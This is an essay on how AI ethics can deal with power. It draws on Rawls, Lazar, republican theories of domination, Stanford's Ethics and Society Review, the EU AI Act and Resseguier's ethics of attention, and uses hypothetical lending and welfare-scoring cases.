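The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, they wouldn't know anyone's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or education, including their own. They couldn't favour themselves, so their choice would be fair. Rawls thought they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The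 other allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

In Rawls's theory, the veil of ignorance makes the choice of principles fair by keeping people from knowing their own place in society. Resseguier's title seems to treat the veil as something that keeps ethicists from seeing power and inequality, and that they should therefore lift. This is a little unfair to Rawls, because the people behind his veil still know general facts about how societies work. They could know that majorities often oppress minorities, and choose principles that guard against it.

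In his 2005 essay "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology", the philosopher Charles Mills argued that philosophers who start by imagining a perfectly just society leave out actual oppression, such as slavery and its consequences, and so help to hide it. He later added that Rawls's theory doesn't cover how to correct past racial injustices.

Silva applies this criticism to AI by extending a real classroom exercise. In 1968 an Iowa teacher, Jane Elliott, told her class that blue-eyed people were cleaner and smarter than brown-eyed people, and gave the blue-eyed children extra playtime. Silva imagines that Elliott also seats the brown-eyed children in a back corner. After some weeks, Elliott no longer notices when Suzy, a bright brown-eyed girl, raises her hand, because Elliott has got used to not looking that way. No rule requires her to ignore Suzy. Silva compares this with a recruiting tool at Amazon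 that favoured men because Amazon had trained it on the CVs of past recruits, most of whom were men. Someone could know exactly what a just classroom or labour market looks like and still fail to notice either problem.

Silva also reports a defence of Rawls by the philosopher A. John Simmons, who says that Rawls meant to describe the goal and the permissible ways of moving towards it, not to provide a remedy for each injustice. A follower of Rawls can add that ignoring Suzy plainly violates fair equality of opportunity. Both replies are sound, but much of Mills's objection stands, because somebody still has to find out that Suzy has her hand up. Rawls's principles may also not apply to companies at all. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether they apply only to institutions with legal powers of coercion. If so, they would not cover a firm that decides who gets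 an interview across a whole region.

Whether the veil helps the worst off is partly an empirical matter. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in Britain. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would harvest as many trees as possible, which helped the players in the richest fields, or harvest trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants were randomly assigned to choose either before they knew which field was theirs, as behind Rawls's veil, or after.

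People behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged more often in four of the five studies. In the two largest, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times those of people who knew their field. Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

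The effect vanished in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only the charts. So the effect depends on the wording of the options. Weidinger and colleagues also conclude that participants chose more out of concern for fairness than fear of risk, because those who mentioned fairness were much more likely to help the disadvantaged. But they asked for reasons after the choice, and people who have just helped the disadvantaged may well call it fair whatever their reason was. The veil also made a difference in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were bots and so had no other people to treat fairly.

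Even with these doubts, the experiments count against the idea that impartial principles always serve the powerful. People who didn't know their own position mostly chose the rule that favoured the worst off, and a company could write that rule into its guideline, which would make it better than most. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that experiments like theirs can't determine the principles for AI on their own, and that doing so requires "democratically legitimate avenues".

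The game shows why they needed to add that. The researchers decided that there would be an assistant and which two rules it could follow, and they told each participant that his or her choice alone would set the rule for the whole group. They left the question of what happens when a player owns the assistant to later research. A player in the poorest field could get all the help the rule allowed, but would have had no say if the person choosing had preferred the other rule.

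## Ethics as a limit on power over

Someone who chooses a rule for other people has power over them, even if the rule favours the poorest field. Resseguier's first task for ethics is to stop people from abusing such power. But power over others isn't always wrong, since a good basketball coach has it over the players, so anyone who takes on this task has to say when it is wrong.

### Ends, procedures and standing

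The philosopher Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that power over people always needs a justification. Such power puts their freedom at risk and makes them less than equal to whoever holds it, even if that person treats them well. And if a few people set the terms for everyone else, the community isn't governing itself. AI makes these objections more pressing because it lets fewer people control more of what others do. A lender that once had to chase a late car payment can now use software to disable the car until payments resume.

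A good enough purpose can override the objections, as in an emergency. Lazar thinks that in normal times the powerful should instead answer them by meeting three standards. They must use their power for justified ends. They must follow proper procedures, which usually means treating like cases alike, letting people find out why a decision went against them and contest it, and facing review and possible dismissal. And they must have the right to hold the power at all.

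Lazar illustrates the last standard with Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. The apps needed Google's and Apple's cooperation to work well on phones, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual tracing by health officials. Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice, though he doesn't say that the companies struck the wrong balance.

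Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, discusses a harder case, Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Lazar finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but denies that it has the authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. In Lazar's view, such authority has to come from the people subject to it, through democratic procedures. Few private institutions could meet this standard. Lazar does allow that a person or company may properly decide some matters alone, so how widely the standard applies depends on which matters those are.

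### Domination without harm

Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) has a stricter view of freedom. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Philip Pettit's definition of domination, the best known in this tradition. It says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still dominated, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. Someone with a bad-tempered spouse may flatter them all evening to avoid a row, so the spouse controls them without doing anything. Pettit's remedy is "antipower", the means to hold the powerful to account.

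In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) uses this theory to criticise AI ethics. Maas argues that most guidelines rest on John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. In these guidelines, transparency is a way to minimise harm, for example, and privacy is protection against data breaches. A company can then satisfy the guideline without being accountable to anyone, as long as its system causes no harm. Maas's example of a wrong that doesn't depend on harm is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters. Maas argues that even if the advertisements changed no votes, the company should never have been in a position to try.

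It is hard to show that the guidelines' ideas came from Mill, and Maas acknowledges exceptions, such as the respect for human autonomy in the EU's guidelines. Most guidelines also list responsibility among their values, so their writers had at least thought about accountability. Maas's better point is that when a company promises to be accountable but audits itself, nobody outside the company can stop it.

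### A fair lender that nobody can challenge

Suppose one lender makes nearly all the small business loans in a city. It uses a model to predict who will repay, and outside auditors confirm that the model is equally accurate for every ethnic group. Each year the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would have repaid. One of the 100 is a hairdresser who needs £4,000 for a new boiler. Her file wrongly includes a stranger's unpaid debt. Her refusal letter gives no reason, and the lender doesn't hear appeals.

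The lender meets Lazar's standard for ends, since it aims to lend to people who can repay and treats every group alike. It fails on procedure because it doesn't give reasons or hear appeals. If it did, and 60 of the 100 could prove a mistake in their files, those 60 would get loans that a fair model had denied them. An appeal would also give the hairdresser a little power over the lender, which Lazar values for its own sake.

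On the question of standing, the lender can reply that it is lending its own money. Lazar answers that the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. The hairdresser therefore has a stronger complaint against the only lender in the city than she would against one of twenty, although Lazar doesn't say how many lenders would be enough.

Pettit's definition is hard to apply here because it requires interference, which he describes as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A lender that turns the hairdresser away leaves her with the choices she already had. Maas avoids this difficulty by following the political theorist Frank Lovett, who defines domination in terms of dependence and measures dependence by how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. In the case of a bank's loan model, Maas says, the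 degree of domination depends on whether there is another bank, how badly the applicant needs the money, and whether the bank makes somebody answerable for the results. On this account the city's lender also dominates the people it approves, because they depend as much as the people it rejects on a decision that the lender doesn't have to justify to anyone.

Lazar and republicans disagree about a lender that is very unlikely to misbehave. Suppose its managers have been scrupulous for thirty years, and the chance that they will ever abuse their position is 1 in 10,000. Lazar understands freedom as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, so on this view the lender poses almost no threat to freedom. A republican still objects as long as the managers could abuse their position with impunity. Lazar rejects this standard because nobody can remove every possibility of arbitrary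 interference, and because it combines concerns about freedom, equality and self-government into a single value. The first reason is strong, since a regulator powerful enough to rule out all misconduct by lenders could misuse that power itself. But the dispute makes little difference to the hairdresser, because Lazar still objects to the lender on grounds of equality and self-government. On either view, the lender should give reasons and answer to somebody outside.

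The model may also have freed the hairdresser from having to charm a branch manager. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated decisions can reduce domination, because software has no moods and leaves officials less discretion. Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that customers must be able to challenge the decisions, or else the model may "simply transmit the will of its creators". A branch manager, however, might have noticed that the debt belonged to someone else. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, points out that people can break or reinterpret a social rule when the situation calls for it, while software mostly forces them to follow its rules.

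A right of appeal wouldn't help the hairdresser much either if she couldn't use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal power to override an AI system far more capable than its overseers is insufficient if people lack the practical ability to exercise it. The independence of central banks is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. If the lender sends the hairdresser 400 pages of model documentation and gives her two weeks to reply, she has a formal right of appeal but no practical ability to use it.

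### Research ethics committees

Resseguier's example of ethics that can be enforced is research ethics. In the United States, review boards at universities and hospitals check studies on people. According to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, a board can approve a project, refuse it or require changes. Researchers may not collect data until they have approval, so a board can stop a study before anyone gets hurt.

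A board can use its powers only on much narrower grounds, because it may consider only the risks to people taking part in the study. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote the federal guidance, under which boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford's board doesn't treat a project as research on human subjects if it studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. A team that built the lender's model from old loan files would probably never have to go before a board, even though the model could affect every small business in the city.

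Public funders in Europe have applied ethics review more broadly. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, officials put every proposal considered for funding through an ethics procedure. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, applicants filled in a checklist of the issues they saw in their own work, and two or more outside experts examined each proposal that went on to full screening. Such systems are weakest where they rely on the applicant's own statement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that when funders ask about a project's wider impact, they tend to ask about public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention risks.

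Even where committees have real power, researchers can come to see approval as a hurdle. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) report that approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some, and propose that committees also review studies afterwards. Retrospective review would matter even more for AI products, because much of the harm depends on who buys them and how the buyers use them.

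### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the risks that its research ethics board leaves out. Bernstein and colleagues designed the review and attached it to grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Researchers can't receive the money until they have completed the review.

Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It then names principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and explains how the project's design applies them. After HAI chooses the proposals it would like to fund, at least two members of an academic panel read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel's members come from departments including computer science, anthropology and medicine. The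 panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants for a written response, sometimes more than once. As a last resort, it can recommend that HAI not fund a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the small projects, its members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. When the panel asked a team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, the team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present.

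Lead researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Interviews with 16 grantees suggested a more modest effect. Four could name a specific change they had made, and two of those described significant changes. One engineer was thinking of rebuilding a whole project around privacy. Six others expected changes later, because their work had barely begun.

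These results are promising but weak. The researchers were judging their own conduct, a few had applied for the grants because of the review, and Bernstein and colleagues had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. It is also hard to tell why there were no rejections. The threat of losing money may have made applicants careful, or the panel may have been reluctant to use it against colleagues.

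One case suggests some reluctance. A team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and acknowledged that oppressive employers could use them to watch their staff. The panel asked which design features would prevent this. The team explained how it would protect the data, but not what should happen after a company started selling the sensors. After the team agreed to explain the privacy features and why they mattered in all its papers, the panel recommended the project. Those explanations might persuade some engineers, but they won't restrain employers who don't read the papers.

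By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. When a project's safeguards are too weak, the panel tells the funder that the likely benefits don't outweigh the risk. Stanford HAI doesn't report how often this has happened.

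### Review inside companies

A company could copy the Stanford design by requiring teams to pass a review before they get something they want, such as permission to hire, as Bernstein and colleagues suggest. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues took from it the idea of considering communities and societies as well as individuals.

Managers would still decide whether reviewers could stop a project, as the test for symbolic ethics offices assumes. Reviewers would base their objections on the company's own principles, which the company can rewrite, and the sanction would be a delay or a smaller budget. Internal reviewers' one advantage is that they can see a product while it is still easy to change. An outsider may not learn that the lender has a model until applicants receive refusals.

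Maas objects that, under this arrangement, the same party exercises the power and checks it. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did in emissions tests because they had written it to cheat, but nobody who knew about it had a reason to stop them. So internal review works best against mistakes that managers would want to hear about, and worst against profitable conduct that they already know about.

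### What the EU AI Act gives the hairdresser

Laws can bind the managers as well. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can order a company to correct an AI system that breaks the Act's requirements or take it off the market. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that sort job applications.

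If the hairdresser lived in the EU and had applied in her own name, she could use two provisions. When a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 85 would let her complain to the national authority if she thought the lender had broken the Act. Neither article entitles her to have the decision reversed. To seek a reversal, she would do better with the EU's older data protection law, which lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for human review.

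She may also have to wait. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require the lender to keep the records or arrange the human oversight that would make an explanation useful.

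The Commission's original 2021 proposal let companies check most high-risk systems themselves and required outside assessors only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. Maas also warned that "ethics washing" could become "regulation washing", in which a company certifies its own compliance and nobody looks closely. The final Act kept self-assessment for lending and most of the other listed uses. Unlike a voluntary guideline, though, it lets an authority demand the paperwork and punish a company for a false declaration. How effective this is will depend on whether the authorities have enough staff to review the paperwork.

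### Whether ethics helps or displaces regulation

Critics such as Wagner and Metzinger treat ethics as a rival to law because they think every guideline gives legislators an excuse to wait. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, accept much of this. They say the real purpose of corporate ethics boards is political, and that a board succeeds if it prevents or weakens a law. They also complain that the EU expert group's draft guidelines reduced fundamental rights to principles such as "do good", which lost most of the rights' legal meaning.

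Delacroix and Wagner think ethics and law don't have to compete. Law limits what powerful people can do, and ethics gives everyone else a way to question whether the law is any good. They want ethics to be regulation's "critical best friend", and offer British health care as an example of how the two can improve each other.

The history of research ethics supports them. For decades, American government doctors in the Tuskegee study left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. After the scandal, a national commission published the Belmont Report of 1979, which named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These are as vague as the principles in AI guidelines, but the government turned them into binding rules that review boards now apply to studies. Alpsancar, drawing on Mittelstadt, adds that principles work in medicine because doctors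 share a professional identity and a common aim, and are strictly regulated. Software developers have no comparable profession, though Delacroix and Wagner discuss a bill in Quebec that would have brought computing under the licensing rules for engineers.

Law can also make ethics worse, because complex legal rules can make a research ethics board merely cosmetic. Bernstein and colleagues were glad that no regulation governed their review, because they could change it as they learned. But the review covers only researchers who want HAI's money.

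The record in Europe fits neither view neatly. The Commission's experts put off discussing laws until they had finished their guidelines, but the EU adopted the AI Act five years later, so the guidelines at most delayed regulation. In 2026, legislators postponed the high-risk duties by amending the Act, without accepting a guideline in its place. Ethics can displace law, but governments can also weaken a law without invoking ethics.

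A particular company's ethics review is better judged by what it leaves for a regulator to use. If the city's lender set up an appeals panel and published every mistake it found, a regulator could use those records to write rules for all lenders. If the lender kept the records private and cited the panel as a reason not to regulate lending, the panel would be displacing regulation, however many individual refusals it overturned. A company could publish some records and still cite its panel to argue against regulation, so it would be a mistake to judge the panel only by its decisions.

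### What protection leaves out

Suppose the hairdresser gets everything these safeguards could offer. The lender explains its refusal, a person corrects her file, she receives the £4,000, and an authority fines the lender for the delay. She is now well protected against abuse, but she may still want something the lender doesn't do. Perhaps she and five other tenants would like to borrow together to buy the building they rent, but the lender makes loans only to single businesses. They have no refusal to appeal against, and no say in what the lender offers or what counts as a good risk in its model.

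The same limit applies to review boards, because they respond to projects that other people have designed. Stanford HAI reports that in 26% of projects its panel found a risk of excluding affected communities from the work. The panel sometimes presses researchers to consult those communities. But its members are academics, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation, and the grants are for Stanford's own researchers, so a community that would prefer a different project cannot submit one.

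## Ethics as the promotion of power to

The lender doesn't offer the kind of loan the hairdresser and her fellow tenants want, so no appeals panel can award it to them. Resseguier's second task for ethics, promoting people's power to act, covers needs like theirs. The idea grew out of her earlier work with Rowena Rodrigues, a colleague at the firm Trilateral Research, on why AI ethics seemed so weak.

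### Ethics as an imitation of law

In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020), Resseguier and Rodrigues argued that AI ethics was largely ineffective because people were using it as a substitute for law. Industry can easily manipulate principles that look like law but aren't binding. They also thought this was a waste, because ethics has "powerful teeth" of its own that AI ethics barely uses.

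They call the view they reject a "law conception of ethics", a phrase from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In 1958 she argued that people still talked about moral obligation as if someone had laid down a moral law, although many no longer believed in a divine lawgiver. AI guidelines likewise sound like laws, but no legislature has enacted them.

Segerdahl, who edits an ethics blog at Uppsala University, explains that Resseguier and Rodrigues would give ethics teeth by having it constantly renew people's ability to see what is new. AI keeps producing situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as new ways for governments to watch people and new kinds of dependence on technology. To notice these, ethicists need to work closely with social scientists. Segerdahl adds that ethicists need to question their own discipline, because people comfortable with established concepts tend to see only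 what those concepts cover.

"Teeth" is an odd name for this ability, since seeing a problem doesn't stop anyone from causing it. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the line about teeth and agrees that ethics shouldn't be a soft version of the law, but concludes that the practical need is for regulation. Ethics is also not the only way to see what is new. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that modern law can improve people's moral perception, and worries that AI in the courts will disrupt this. For example, if a tribunal rules for the first time that a claimant deserves compensation for a week without benefits after a software error, officials who used to think of such weeks as ordinary delays may begin to count them.

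Resseguier later gave a clearer account of how rules and attention fit together. In a November 2023 talk, *Developing research ethics for AI*, she divided ethics into norms and an ongoing process of attention and reflection. The process produces norms and changes them, and the norms give the process some structure. She thinks AI ethics has confused the two and so weakened both. Companies can manipulate the norms because nobody enforces them, while the reflection is superficial, pays little attention to context and doesn't question power relations.

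She proposes strengthening each part separately. Norms need mechanisms that impose compliance, such as the ethics requirements for EU-funded projects. Reflection needs to continue throughout a project, with help from social scientists. Resseguier (2024), in *Research Ethics Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same two demands, and Resseguier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, describe review by research ethics committees as a powerful but underdeveloped way to make AI ethics effective.

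This answers most of the worry that ethics lacks force, because the force comes from the enforced norms. It also explains how Resseguier could criticize ethics for imitating law in 2020 and still keep a place for soft law in the 2023 chapter. Soft law is useful when an institution makes people comply with it and nobody mistakes it for the whole of ethics.

### Attention and the ethics of care

*Ethics as attention to context* (Resseguier and Rodrigues, 2021) takes much of its idea of attention from the ethics of care, which began in the 1980s with the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan. Gilligan objected to a scale of moral development that gave its highest scores to people who reasoned from universal principles. Her best-known example compares two eleven-year-olds' answers to a story about a man called Heinz, who can't afford a drug that would save his wife's life. Jake weighed life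 against property and said that Heinz should steal the drug. Amy thought Heinz should look for another way, such as borrowing the money, because if he went to prison his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her. The scale gave Jake the higher score. Gilligan thought that Amy was reasoning just as well, but about the relationships between the people in the story, which the scale didn't measure.

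*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes a definition of care as "contextualized responsiveness to particular others", which goes beyond listing rules or calculating consequences. One of its examples is software that helps decide which students a university programme accepts. An applicant from a poor district may have lower grades because her school lacked good teachers and supplies, and she may have needed unusual determination to earn those grades, but a formula that uses only grades does not take this into account.

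Resseguier and Rodrigues argue that this kind of omission is built into ethics that starts from principles. Philosophers arrive at impartial principles by setting aside people's race, sex, class and nationality, as Rawls did with his veil of ignorance. The AI industry makes the problem worse by presenting its products as immaterial. The "cloud" consists of enormous data centres that use a great deal of energy, and systems that companies describe as fully automated depend on badly paid workers who label data and have no social security. An ethicist who considers only the software will miss the energy use and the workers. *Which ethics for the ethics of artificial intelligence?* also calls for an "ethics of attention". It points out that discussions of AI often picture a person facing a machine and leave out the organisation around them.

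For Resseguier and Rodrigues, paying attention means finding out how developers made a system and where people intend to use it. An ethicist working with crime data, for example, should know which injustices shaped the records. Paying attention also means examining power relations between social groups. Resseguier and Rodrigues borrow the term "privilege hazard" from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* to describe how people with good educations and respected credentials are poorly equipped to recognise oppression. Most people who write AI guidelines have both.

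The history of research ethics gives some support for starting from cases. The American commission that wrote the Belmont Report had members from very different professional and religious backgrounds. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who both worked with it, recalled that the members usually agreed about what to do in a particular case but began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their answers. Jonsen and Toulmin later wrote a book in favour of case-based ethics, so their recollection may be partial. The commission is also famous today for its three principles, which suggests that agreement on cases isn't much use to outsiders until somebody turns it into a rule they can apply.

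### Whose capacity to act

Resseguier and Rodrigues ask how anyone could give ethical guidance in advance if ethics is mainly attention to particular situations. They reply that guidance should enable people to work out the right course of action for themselves. They call this ability "normative capacity", a term from the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem. Canguilhem thought that a healthy organism can set itself new norms when its surroundings change, while a sick one copes only within a narrow range of conditions. Similarly, a developer with normative capacity can handle a problem that the writers of the company's guideline didn't foresee.

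The developer is their main example. They cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers agreed it was important to consider the consequences of new technologies for people and society, and 81% of those working in AI wanted more opportunities to assess their products' effects. An ethicist with fixed ideas about what engineers should do is therefore likely to be patronising. It would be more useful to give engineers impact assessments and practical guidance, and to protect whistleblowers and trade unionists, so that workers can act on the moral sense they already have. Resseguier and Rodrigues mention the Google employees who protested against Project Maven.

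An engineer who can safely refuse to build a system that scores welfare claimants has gained power to act, but claimants benefit only if the engineer does refuse and nobody else takes the job. Relying on engineers' consciences may also be a mistake. In a paper announced in McGill University's *New Publication* (2025), Jocelyn Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel observe that non-binding codes seem to have failed to improve practice in AI organisations. They put more weight on binding rules and the design of institutions than on getting practitioners to absorb principles.

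### The argument for power to

In the 2023 chapter, Resseguier moves from an ethics that includes the capacity to act to one that "places capacity of action at its heart". She no longer presents this capacity mainly as something developers need. The chapter is about structures of power and inequality, so the natural candidates are the people whom those structures put at a disadvantage. Together with the two articles, it supports an argument along these lines:

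1. AI keeps creating situations that existing rules don't cover.
2. To judge such a situation well, somebody has to attend to its particulars, including who has power over whom.
3. People in privileged positions often miss what people under their power can see.
4. Seeing a wrong changes little unless the people who see it can act.
5. Limits on power over people don't give them that ability.
6. Ethics should therefore also promote the power to act of people who are subject to AI.

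Resseguier and Rodrigues state the first three premises more or less directly. The fourth applies what they say about developers to everyone. The fifth explains why Resseguier needs two tasks for ethics rather than one, and the hairdresser's wish to buy her building supports this premise.

The third premise needs the most care. The forklift driver knows that employers keep rejecting her, but she can't see that the software takes off points for the years she spent looking after her father. Someone at the supplier can see that at once. The people subject to a system usually know how it affects their lives, and its makers usually know how it works, so the premise supports combining their knowledge rather than trusting the driver about everything.

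The argument also doesn't show that claimants or rejected applicants must themselves act on what they see, even if somebody must be able to. A public ombudsman who listened carefully could act for them, and would probably know the law better. A defender of the argument can answer that they would then depend on the ombudsman's willingness to listen, which is the same objection that republicans make to a kind master. This is a good reason to give claimants some power of their own, though many may still prefer to let an ombudsman do most of the work.

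### The welfare score again

The example of the ethical company that scored welfare claimants for a city can show how this ethics compares with a guideline. Suppose the city has 10,000 claimants and suspends the payments of 400 of them each year. A caseworker finds that 100 of the 400 have committed fraud. The other 300 get their money back after an average of three weeks.

A reviewer using a typical guideline would ask about equal error rates, clear explanations, data security and responsibility for mistakes. As before, the company has good answers.

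A reviewer who followed Resseguier would want to know why the city looks for fraud at all, and who suggested it. She would spend time in the benefits office, finding out how people manage for three weeks without money and what they have stopped doing for fear of a high score. Suppose she learns that a recent change of address raises the score. Women who have left violent partners move often, and after several suspensions a local shelter began advising them not to report their new addresses. This breaks the benefit rules, so fear of a fraud detection system has led honest claimants to commit a real offence. The company's tests didn't reveal this problem because nobody had thought to compare people by how often they move.

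The company could now add frequent movers to its fairness tests, and a later guideline could require every supplier to do so. This is how attention changes norms in Resseguier's account. Although a defender of guidelines could fairly credit the later guideline with getting suppliers to run these tests, somebody had to visit the benefits office first, which the original guideline gave nobody a reason to do.

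The reviewer would then ask what claimants could do that they can't do now. The city could use the same data to look for people it owes money to. If 1,500 families are missing a supplement of £20 a week, together they lose £1.56 million a year. The 100 frauds would have to average £15,600 each to cost the city as much.

If officials ran this search and paid the families, the families would gain "power to", because they could do more with their lives. But the officials could cancel the search the following year without consulting anybody. If a claimants' association could require the city to repeat the search every year, its members would also gain some "power over" the officials, and the payments would no longer depend on anyone's goodwill.

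### Is attention too vague to follow?

A city official deciding whether to renew the company's contract may find this interesting and still not know what to do. Resseguier and Rodrigues reply that no guidance can dictate the right answer in a particular case. Even a research ethics committee with detailed rules needs people who can interpret them. That is true, but the official could reasonably ask how much attention is enough, and Resseguier and Rodrigues don't offer a way to tell.

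Their 2021 article ends with recommendations to six groups, from ethicists to teachers of computing. Some, such as "Be wary of the AI hype", are as general as those in corporate guidelines. Others are more specific. Developers should consider not building a system if its problems are too severe and too difficult to mitigate, and somebody should assess a system's effects before, during and after its use. An official could apply both recommendations to the welfare score.

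Vagueness also makes an ethics easy to fake. A company that promises constantly renewed attention to context can always offer meeting minutes as proof, whereas an audit can show that it has broken a promise of equal error rates. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) warns that others might cite its own framework as a form of ethics washing, without the "situated reflection" on stakeholders, power relations and likely effects that it requires. It asks readers to check whether the approach meaningfully changes research and decisions, and to reject whatever doesn't improve protection, participation or accountability.

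That is a reasonable test for the city too. If years of careful attention have never changed a design or stopped a purchase, an outsider has no reason to believe the attention is real. The danger that attention can be faked is also the best argument for combining it with enforceable norms, as Resseguier insists, because an auditor can check whether norms are followed even when the attention is poor.

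### Conflicting powers and unpaid work

Suppose the city has one spare team of caseworkers. The team can cut the wait for wrongly suspended payments from three weeks to one, which would help 300 people a year, or it can look for the 1,500 families with unclaimed supplements. Either choice would increase the power to act of people who have very little. An ethics of promoting that power supports both choices but gives the city no basis for choosing between them.

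Giving priority to historically excluded groups won't settle the conflict, because both sets of claimants may belong to such groups. Someone still has to judge whether three weeks with no income is worse than a year of getting £20 a week too little, taking into account how many people each affects. Theories of justice are meant to help with such comparisons. They also help explain why some powers should not grow, such as the supplier's power to change the score without telling anyone. Resseguier and Rodrigues can accept this, because they offer attention as a complement to principles. But it makes the principles indispensable, and the ethics of "power to" is incomplete without an account of who should get how much.

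The objection about unpaid work is more practical. If 12 claimants attend a three-hour meeting with the city every month, they give up 432 hours a year between them, while the officials and the supplier's staff are paid to be there. Critics of care ethics have long worried that praising care would leave women doing even more of it unpaid, and an ethics that values the insights of excluded people could exploit them in a similar way. Giving claimants the power to challenge a score could also give the city an excuse, since officials may blame those who don't use it.

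Paying the claimants for their time would deal with part of this. Resseguier and Rodrigues also address all their recommendations to people who work in or around AI: ethicists, companies, developers, policymakers, funders and teachers. They require nothing of the communities that AI affects, which protects those communities from extra work but leaves them passive, as people whom the professionals should engage with and whose perspective they should consider. An ethics centred on the capacity to act needs to treat claimants as people who may act on their own initiative, without making them responsible for repairing a system they didn't choose.

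### Whether rights already do the work

A human rights lawyer might question what the new ethics adds, since rights to social security, privacy, a fair hearing and freedom of association would give claimants most of what they need and could be enforced in court. Some of these rights already provide power to act. A claimant with a right of appeal can start a process that officials are not free to ignore, and freedom of association lets her organise with others.

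Resseguier and Rodrigues themselves prefer law for dealing with known and serious dangers. They cite a warning from the campaign group Access Now that an "ethics"-based approach to face recognition would expose millions of people to possible rights violations, with little or no recourse. They want ethicists to say openly when self-regulation won't work.

The argument for going beyond rights is that a right doesn't help people who can't use it, and that nobody can claim a right against a harm nobody has noticed. The women in the shelter had a right to their benefits throughout, but they were afraid to risk a suspension, and no lawyer could have taken up the problem with addresses before somebody found it.

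Resseguier's conclusion still has precedents in philosophy. Since the 1980s, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have developed the "capabilities approach", which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. Rosalie Waelen has argued that AI ethics resembles critical theory. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her work describes critical theory as any attempt to work out what is wrong with a society and change it so that its members become freer and more powerful. A rights-based ethics that took people's practical abilities seriously would recommend much the same things as Resseguier. She adds the link with attention, which gives ethicists a reason to look for abilities that people lack and that no list of rights mentions yet.

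### Other ways to bring power into ethics

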